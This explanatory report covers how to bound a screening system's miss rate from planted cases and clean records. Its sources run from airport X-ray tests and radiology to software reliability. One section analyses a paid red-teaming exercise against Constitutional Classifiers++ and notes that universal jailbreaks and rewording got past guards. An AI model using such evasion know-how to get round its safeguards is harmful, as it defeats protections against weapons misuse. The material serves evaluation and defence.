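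Many countries require airports to use such software, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) writes in *Covert Testing* that it has tens of thousands of these images and regularly adds new ones based on intelligence.

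Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the combined images and judged about 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, the threat was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

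Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the hit rate to overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. In their figures, 34 of every 100 images were unrealistic, and screeners caught 88 of every 100 overall. If screeners caught all 34 unrealistic images, they caught 54 of the other 66. As a rough estimate, the miss rate on realistic images would then be 18%, compared with 12% for all images. A real attacker might also hide a weapon better than the software does.

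The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do well on a certification test. Similarly, an operator can use a fixed set of planted cases to check whether a new version of a classifier is worse than the old one. The planted cases can be less realistic for this comparison than for estimating the miss rate on real cases.

TSA also sends role players through checkpoints with prohibited items. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to the US Senate from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that an independent contractor's tests indicated TSA's own covert tests had probably overstated screeners' performance. Some airports had also failed to report required test data. A later GAO audit, also titled *Aviation Security*, found that TSA had improved its covert testing but needed to base more of the tests on risk.

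### What 300 caught cases prove

If a screen catches all 300 planted cases, its miss rate for cases like them is below 1% at 95% confidence. But if the planted cases resemble only 90% of the real ones, the screen could miss all of the other 10%, which the test didn't cover. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or about 11%.

More planted cases of the same kinds hardly help, as the table shows.

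| Share of real cases that the planted ones resemble | Highest overall miss rate, 300 caught | Highest overall miss rate, 3,000 caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50.0% |

Raising coverage from 90% to 95% with the original 300 planted cases lowers the bound by five percentage points, while planting 3,000 cases at 90% coverage lowers it by less than one.

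The 11% is a worst case, because a screen will usually catch some unfamiliar cases. If it caught half of them, the bound would be about 6%. But an operator would need evidence that it does, because Karne's tests showed that a change of wording alone can defeat a guard.

The coverage is also hard to estimate. The plant could take the high-consequence problems that staff found independently of the screen and check how many resemble something in the planted set. If 18 of 20 do, the best estimate is 90%, but the true share could be as low as 72%. Staff may also overlook the same unusual problems that the people who wrote the planted cases didn't think of.

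### People miss more when targets are rare

Planting 300 cases would also affect the reviewers who read flagged reports. If the example plant's screen flagged 300 planted reports as well as the usual ones, dangerous reports would rise from 8.8% to 29% of the flagged pile, and reviewers would probably become better at spotting them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

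Professionals are affected too. In the hospital experiment that WBUR describes, half of the 100 added scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers when the scans were scattered through their normal work, but 12% when they read all 100 in one sitting. The difference between the two rates is the important result. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers, cautioned that the 30% did not measure the radiologists' usual performance.

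In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained airport officers also miss rare targets. The officers searched five sets of X-rays, and banned objects were common only in the fourth. They did better on that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

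A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets as a whole are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get into the habit of answering "no target" too quickly, while Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention.

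All of these studies used images, so the percentages may not carry over to reading a report about a pump. If the effect exists for text, it could affect the example plant. The rate in the plant's flagged pile is 8.8%, close to the 10% that Dewis and colleagues used as their rare condition. The rate in the passed reports that auditors read is 0.06%, lower than that of the rarest items in the game.

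Planted cases can make reviewers more alert, but perhaps only to the kinds planted. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar shapes, with each letter present in 10% of the ordinary trials. They then added 50 trials that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. When all the added trials contained the same letter, the students found more of that letter in the ordinary trials but no more of the other. When the added trials were split 80/20 between the two letters, the students found more of both.

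Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that researchers tried, including forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

So reviewers' miss rate on planted cases may underestimate their miss rate on other kinds of danger, and it may rise once the planting stops. A facility could avoid most of this distortion by planting only ten cases a year, which would raise the share of dangerous reports in the flagged pile from 8.8% to 9.6%, but planting 300 cases would then take 30 years. The frequency of dangerous reports doesn't affect how a classifier with fixed settings performs on each one, so the facility can run 300 cases through the classifier separately and use the few planted in live screening to test people and settings.

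### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the probe-based system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, with rewards of up to $35,000. The red-teamers had to find a method that would make the model answer eight set questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist based on answers from an unprotected model. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. A method that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

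The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. It took 30 hours to discover. No method succeeded on all eight questions. The table compares this result with those for the earlier designs.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
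| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column is not a miss rate. If a method extracted harmful answers to five of the questions, the system would have missed all five, but the count of vulnerabilities would not increase. The number of attempts includes every query from any participant who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so some of those queries may have been harmless.

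The attempts are also not independent trials. On average, the red-teamers made 114 an hour, or about one every half minute. That is too fast for each attempt to be a new idea, so most were probably variations on earlier ones. If the system stops one variation, it will probably stop the next too, and a person who finds an idea that works can use it repeatedly.

Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of one person's attempts. If 100 people had each made 1,980 attempts with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor would be about 199, and the 198,000 attempts would count as about 1,000 independent ones.

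Finding only one vulnerability would be weak evidence that the final design is more robust than the one before it, even if all the attempts were independent. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of revealing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test after the first two designs by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions and shifting the rewards towards methods that worked on more questions.

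The result also depends on who attacks and with what tools. Participants in the reward programme found no method that got past the design with a small and a larger classifier and drew answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the programme did find universal attacks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The 1,736 hours spent on the final design are about 43 working weeks for one person, and a determined group could spend far longer.

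### Multiplying two failure rates

Testers sometimes estimate a system's accident rate by multiplying two separately measured rates instead of testing the whole system. Suppose a self-driving car's controller causes a dangerous situation on one trip in 1,000, and a separate safety monitor fails to deal with one in 1,000 of those. Multiplying the rates gives one accident per million trips. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about three million accident-free trips. Checking the monitor separately takes only about 3,000 staged dangerous situations, and measuring the controller's rate takes thousands of ordinary trips.

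*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution "illusory" because the monitor's miss rate depends on which dangerous situations the controller causes, and further training of the controller changes those situations.

A made-up example shows how a monitor's miss rate can change when the controller is trained further. In a million kilometres, the controller causes 90 dangerous situations that are easy for the monitor to catch and 10 that are hard. The monitor misses 1% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. If every miss causes an accident, there are 5.9 accidents on average, and the miss rate is 5.9%. Further training then eliminates 80 of the easy situations. With 20 situations left, the old miss rate would give 1.2 accidents, but the average is actually 5.1 because all the hard situations remain. If training also increased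 the hard ones from 10 to 12, the average would be 6.1 accidents, more than before the training, even though the total number of dangerous situations fell from 100 to 22.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a controller as it learned to drive and tested each in 2,400 scenarios with different routes and traffic. They then replayed each crash with a monitor that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and could brake in the last two seconds. The table compares the second version with the fifth, averaged over four levels of traffic.

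| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor failed to prevent | 26% | 42% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The fifth version drove better than the other, but it crashed more often when both ran with the monitor. Multiplying its crash rate without the monitor by the monitor's old miss rate would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, 39% too low.

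Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their simulated car was far too dangerous for real roads. The monitor reduced crashes with every version, and the monitored car was still safer with the fifth version than with the first.

An AI model and its guard could have the same problem. If developers train the model to refuse a larger share of blunt requests, the dangerous requests it still answers will mostly be indirect ones, which the guards in Karne's test missed more often. Multiplying the model's new failure rate by the guard's miss rate on blunt requests would make the combination look safer than it is.

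The multiplication is correct if testers measure the monitor's miss rate on the dangerous situations that the current controller actually causes. But if those situations occur on one trip in 1,000, collecting 3,000 of them takes three million trips, as many as testing the whole car directly would take. Simulation can make those trips cheaper, if it produces the same mix of dangerous situations as the road. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to retest the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

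## What zero observed misses shows about the miss rate

Suppose the example plant's screen flags all 100 high-consequence reports in one year. The screen may still miss cases, because a screen that misses one case in 200 has a 61% chance of flagging all 100. A clean record can therefore only rule out higher miss rates.

### The rule of three

A screen with a miss rate of *p* catches any one high-consequence case with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, it catches *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

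(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − ⁿ√0.05.

For 100 cases, this is 2.95%. If the true miss rate were any higher, fewer than one year in twenty would be clean.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

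| High-consequence cases, none missed | Exact upper bound | 3 ÷ *n* | Time needed at 100 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | under 3 weeks |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 10 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 7 months |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 1 year |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | 3 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 30 years |

With few cases the approximation is too high, which is safer than being too low. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for series of more than 30 patients. The paper addresses surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations.

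The 3 in the formula is for 95% confidence. It becomes 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. Statistical software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, and its upper limit is about 3.7 ÷ *n*. For 0 misses in 100 cases, the software may therefore give 3.6% instead of 3.0%. Both figures are correct, but 3.6% is the upper limit at 97.5% confidence.

### Which items count

In the formula, *n* is the number of high-consequence cases. Using all 10,000 reports the plant screened in its clean year would give 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%, a hundredth of 3%. That figure is a bound on misses as a share of all reports, not on the miss rate.

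If only five of the 10,000 reports were high-consequence, the miss rate could be as high as 45%. If none were, the record contains no information about the miss rate. With *n* = 0, the chance of a clean record is 100% for every value of *p*, so a screen that flags nothing would have produced the same record. An AI company is in the same position if it has processed a million prompts without a known miss but doesn't know how many were dangerous.

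The bound for one category depends only on the cases in that category. If three of the plant's 100 high-consequence reports concerned a particular safety system, the miss rate for such reports could still be 63%.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, that the miss rate stays constant, and that somebody would notice a miss. Real records often violate these assumptions.

### Clean years by luck

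The same formula gives the chance that a screen with a particular miss rate will have a clean record.

| True miss rate | Chance of no miss in 100 cases | Chance of no miss in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 13% | below 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.6% | below 0.01% |

A year with no observed misses would be strong evidence against the example screen's 5% miss rate but weak evidence against a 1% miss rate. If 20 plants all had screens that miss 1% of cases, about seven would have such a year by chance, and staff at those plants might think their screens were better than the others.

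Now suppose the plant's old manual process missed two of 100 high-consequence reports, and the new screen has missed none of the next 100. This isn't enough to claim an improvement. If both had the same miss rate, the two misses could have fallen anywhere among the 200 cases. The chance that both would fall in the old process's half is

(100 × 99) ÷ (200 × 199) ≈ 25%.

The old process would have needed five misses for this chance to drop below 5%. Even if the plant knew from a long record that the old miss rate was exactly 2%, it would need 149 cases without a miss to show at 95% confidence that the new rate is lower.

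The same problem arises with new drugs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a made-up example about a contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. The old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients. It would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to show that the new agent is safer.

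### Bounds after one or two misses

When the screen has missed some cases, the exact bound is the miss rate that would give a 5% chance of that many misses or fewer. This is the Clopper-Pearson method. For one miss, the equation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The second term is the chance of exactly one miss, which can occur in any of the *n* cases. The table gives the bound after 100 cases and the number of cases needed to lower it to each of three common ceilings.

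| Misses | Bound after 100 cases | Cases needed for 5% | For 1% | For 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

A year with one miss is not much worse evidence than a year with none. But if the plant has nearly reached a bound of 0.1% after 30 years and then finds one miss, it needs about 17 more years to reach that bound.

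The plant also has to decide in advance how many cases to test. Suppose it plans to test 59 cases, and to continue to 93 if it finds one miss. A screen with a true miss rate of 5% would pass this two-step test 7.5% of the time, although either step alone would wrongly pass it no more than 5% of the time.

The same numbers apply when the threshold is set at the lowest score among *n* known cases, even though this guarantees no misses among those cases. The true miss rate can exceed *p* only if none of the *n* cases came from the lowest-scoring share *p* of all high-consequence cases, which again has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kezins and colleagues used 100 harmful texts to set their pessimistic thresholds, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 3% at 95% confidence. Setting the threshold at the second-lowest score is equivalent to allowing one miss, so a 5% bound then requires 93 cases.

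### Misses per year

The harm a plant suffers depends on the number of misses, not on the miss rate alone. A plant with few serious problems may have few misses even if its screen is bad.

A record of zero misses also puts an upper bound on the average number of misses per year. If misses occur independently at an average of *λ* a year, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of none in *T* years as e^(−*λT*). This chance is 5% when *λ* = 3.0 ÷ *T*, which is the 95% upper bound. After one miss in *T* years the bound is 4.7 ÷ *T*, and after two it is 6.3 ÷ *T*.

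After one clean year, the long-run average could therefore be as high as three misses a year, and after ten clean years it could be as high as 0.3. The plant can calculate this bound without knowing how many high-consequence cases it had. If three plants each had one clean year, with 100, five and no high-consequence cases respectively, the bound on misses per year would be three for all of them, but the bounds on their miss rates would be 3%, 45% and 100%. If equipment ages and serious problems become more common, the bound on misses per year no longer holds, but the bound on the miss rate may still hold.

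If each miss costs $10 million, the example screen saves money overall only if it misses at most one case every 11 years. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 34 years without a miss. Ten plants with the same screen and similar reports could together show it in about three and a half years.

### The chance of another clean year

A 95% upper bound of 3% means that if the true miss rate were 3% or higher, a record of zero misses would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't give the probability that the miss rate is below 3%, or that next year will also have no misses. Bayesian statistics can give both probabilities, but it needs a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each miss rate was before the record began.

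The uniform prior treats every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean cases, each miss rate has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced the record. The chance that the next *m* cases are clean as well is the weighted average of (1 − *p*)ᵐ, which works out at

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

When *m* equals *n*, this is (*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1), or about one half, so a clean record of any length has roughly even odds of doubling. After 100 clean cases, the chance that the next 100 are also clean is 101 ÷ 201, or 50.2%. For the next ten cases it is 91%, and for the next 1,000 it is 9%.

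The uniform prior also gives a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 2.9%, almost the same as the classical bound. Other priors meant to express ignorance give quite different answers after a record of zero misses, so this agreement doesn't show that the uniform prior is neutral. The priors in the next table are all beta distributions. Beta(*a*, *b*) is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* misses in *a* + *b* cases.

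| Prior | Average miss rate after 100 clean cases | 95% probability that it is below | Chance that the next 100 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.98% | 2.9% | 50% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 0.50% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.10% | 0.6% | 93% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.09% | 0.3% | 92% |

The first three priors are symmetrical and give half their weight to miss rates above 50%. The smaller the two parameters, the more the prior concentrates near 0% and 100%. A record of zero misses eliminates the upper end and leaves a distribution concentrated near zero. If the data included a fair number of misses, the differences between these priors would hardly matter.

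### Conservative or candid

Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody should call such an analysis objective, and they recommend a prior that reflects what the analyst knows. Beta(1, 999), for example, roughly matches the beliefs of someone who has seen about 1,000 earlier cases without a miss. With that prior, the year without misses changes little, because the miss rate was already 95% likely to be below 0.3%.

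The prior for the contrast agent had an average equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and gave a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no events, there was a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.11%, which is less than the old agent's. The rule of three had given an upper limit of 1.8%. But the prior already implied a chance of about 89% that the new agent was safer than the old one, and the 167 patients raised it only to about 96%. A regulator who didn't share the prior would have little reason to accept the result.

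They also argue that an upper bound isn't always the cautious choice, because an upper bound on a test's false-positive rate can make a positive result look less worrying than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 4,300. At that rate, the chance that she had the disorder was under 2%, compared with about 5% at 1 in 14,000, the average from an informed prior.

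A plant could make the same mistake when it compares a screen with the process it replaces. Using an upper bound for the old process's miss rate exaggerates the improvement. To estimate the expected loss from the next report, the plant should use the average miss rate, because the upper bound is set high on purpose.

### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers had this argument decades ago about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures could contribute to showing this. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

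*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

As in the plant example, engineers would need to have already seen a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also worked backwards from a desired conclusion to the priors that would allow it. Suppose engineers want to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours. Under one of the priors that would allow this, the chance was already 45.8% before the test, and the test raised it by about four percentage points. An observer who is highly confident after a short test must have been nearly as confident before it.

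They also looked at the other evidence engineers rely on, such as good development practice, formal proofs and past projects. Combining this evidence with testing justifies somewhat stronger claims, but they judged that those claims would still fall far short of the highest requirements.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached a similar conclusion without using priors. For software allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

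Butler and Finelli also thought that fixing faults as they appear would not help enough. In an experiment with six programs, the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one program and found that meeting the requirement would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. The common faults show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. An operator who retrains a screen after each miss should expect the same pattern.

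Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for software that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every day needs 16 months. They doubt that this would help with aircraft, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one.

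A screening classifier fits the exception quite well. At a tenth of a second per report, it could process three million stored reports in three and a half days. But the plant doesn't have three million known high-consequence reports, and it gets only 100 new ones a year. Synthetic reports could make up the difference if they resembled real ones closely enough. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests of software feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the test set-up and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

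Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and engineers might take this as proof of independence. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) treat redundant channels as independent when they calculate that redundant camera systems could detect obstacles for driverless freight trains with less than one hazardous failure in ten million hours.

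The plant would face the same difficulty with two screens that each miss 5% of cases. If their misses are independent, the plant has a 78% chance of a year in which no case gets past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, the chance is still 48%.

Ashmore (2014) does not accept so general a conclusion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who follow a standard without doing so may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini would not necessarily disagree. In their 2011 article, they object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They write that what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence required. They had not changed their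 position on the most demanding requirements. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one 20 years earlier.

Showing that a failure rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, by the rule of three, and showing that it is at most one in a billion takes about three billion. The plant's 0.1% ceiling is less strict than either of these, and is hard to demonstrate only because high-consequence reports are so rare.

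### Conservative Bayesian inference

A clean record proves little on its own, so an operator will want to use other evidence as well, such as results from planted cases. That requires a prior, and few people can honestly specify a complete one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a convenient distribution adds unjustified assumptions, which is dangerous when there are few or no failures to correct them.

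In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only part of a prior, such as 80% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable result after the test, and claims no more than that result supports.

Suppose the plant wants to claim that the miss rate is below 1%. The least favourable prior puts 80% of its weight on a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, the worst value within the stated belief. The other 20% sits just above 1%, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After *n* clean cases, the probability that the claim is true is at least

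(0.8 × 0.999ⁿ) ÷ (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

After 100 clean cases, this is 91%. The number of cases needed to reach 95% depends heavily on the starting belief.

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| Classical bound, no prior | 299 |

With a starting confidence of 50%, the plant needs more cases than the classical method requires. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds of confidence mean different things. The classical 95% means that a screen with a miss rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a record with no misses. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the miss rate is below 1%, given the record and the prior. If the plant had good reason to doubt the screen at the start, the classical method may require too few cases.

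The least favourable prior depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived it for claims about future operation without failures. With the same 80% belief and 100 clean cases, their formula gives at least an 85% chance that the next 100 will be clean, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. The least favourable prior now puts the remaining 20% of probability at a miss rate of about 0.85%. A screen with that miss rate could easily have had no misses in the first 100 cases, but would more likely than not miss something in the next 100. A much worse screen would probably have missed a case already. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe this kind of conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for every claim.

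The method still depends on the 80%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a figure on how often similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be sound. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for this. If *k* earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 2). Three earlier screens that all had miss rates of at most 0.1% would justify 80%. But it takes 2,995 clean cases to show that for each screen, so the plant would need very long records from three other screens to shorten its own test. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the software industry still wasn't collecting this kind of evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

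The classical bound uses only the record and can't give the chance of a clean year, but anyone can check it from the numbers of cases and misses. With a Bayesian analysis, the plant can use all its evidence and answer the managers' question, but after a clean record the answer comes largely from the prior. A plant can publish the number of cases and the classical bound, then give any more favourable figure with the belief behind it and the reasons for that belief, so that a regulator who rejects the belief can still use the bound.

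## When a record of zero misses misleads

A year with 100 high-consequence cases and no known misses supports the 3% upper bound on the miss rate only if someone would have noticed a miss, the cases were independent, nobody chose the record because it was clean, and neither the screen nor the stream it screens changed. If one of these conditions fails, the plant can often still calculate a bound, but it will be higher.

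### Misses that nobody notices

Suppose each miss has a probability *d* of being discovered. A case then produces a known miss with probability *dp* instead of *p*, so the clean record only shows that *dp* is below 3%. The upper bound on the miss rate *p* is therefore 3% ÷ *d*.

| Share of misses that come to light | Upper bound after 100 cases with no known miss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
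| 14% | 21% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 2% | none |

The table is based on a known total of 100 cases, but a plant usually knows only about the cases its screen caught. If the screen caught 100 cases, and one in ten misses would come to light but none has, there could still be up to 28 misses, the same as after a 10% audit that finds none. The miss rate could then be as high as 28 ÷ 128, or 22%.

Hospitals show how small *d* can be. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimated that these systems captured 14% of the events that harmed patients in the Medicare programme. A 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also counted events that hospitals had found through other surveillance, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure an improvement. Both reviews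 looked at harm that had already happened, but when a plant wrongly files a serious report as routine, the problem it describes may not have caused any damage yet, which probably makes the mistake harder to notice.

Misses can also take time to surface. If a missed fault causes trouble only after two years, a three-year record can show misses only among cases from its first year. The plant can then count only 100 of its 300 cases, which raises the upper bound on its miss rate from 1% to 3%.

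### Cases that come in groups

If the screen catches one report of a leaking valve, it will probably catch other shifts' reports of the same leak, so ten such reports are not ten independent tests. The correction used earlier for repeated red-teaming attempts applies here too. For 100 cases in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, it divides the number of cases by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 100 cases then count as about 18 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 3% to 15%.

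The 15% bound is close to the worst case for a correlation of 0.5. It applies to a screen that catches every case in most groups and misses slightly more than half of the cases in the others. If instead the screen either caught every case or missed every case in each of half the groups, and the cases in the other half were independent, the bound would be about 6%.

The plant can't estimate the correlation from a record with no misses, because every outcome in it is the same. It could rerun the cases with a threshold high enough to produce some misses and see whether those misses fall in the same groups. Without that test, the safe choice is to count groups instead of cases. This gives a bound of 26%, the same as for the synthetic reports based on ten scenarios.

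A random audit of passed reports avoids part of this problem. Because the auditor chooses the reports at random, the audit gives an upper bound on that year's misses even if they all came from one valve. But a forecast for the next year still depends on how the cases are grouped.

### Records chosen because they are clean

Suppose 20 plants use screens that each miss 3% of cases. Each plant has a 4.8% chance of recording zero misses over 100 cases, so the chance that at least one plant does is 62%. If the vendor then advertises that plant's record, its customers will calculate an upper bound of 3% on the miss rate, even though at least one of the 20 plants was more likely than not to have a record like that by chance.

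If the vendor picked the best of 20 screens, a buyer can correct for that by using 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, which raises the bound to 5.8%. The buyer needs to know how many screens there were to make this correction.

A plant can also pick out a stretch without misses from its own history. A screen that misses 3% of cases has a 79% chance of catching at least 100 in a row somewhere in 1,000 cases. "No misses since March" is weak evidence if the plant chose March because the last miss happened then.

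In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, Dimick and Welch used US Medicare data to study what happens after a record of zero deaths. For each of five risky operations, they identified the hospitals where no patient had died in hospital or within 30 days from 1997 to 1999, and compared their mortality in 2000 with that of all other hospitals.

| Operation | Mortality in 2000, hospitals with no earlier deaths | Mortality in 2000, other hospitals | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
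|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm repair | 6.3% | 5.8% | 1.09 (0.92–1.29) |
| Lung cancer resection | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.96 (0.80–1.15) |
| Colon cancer resection | 6.0% | 6.6% | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Coronary artery bypass | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.81 (0.61–1.04) |
| Pancreatic cancer resection | 11.2% | 8.7% | 1.29 (1.04–1.59) |

Three years without a death did not predict a clearly safer fourth year for any of the operations, and for pancreatic cancer the hospitals with no earlier deaths did worse. The intervals are wide enough to allow a real advantage in some operations, especially coronary bypass, but not mortality close to zero.

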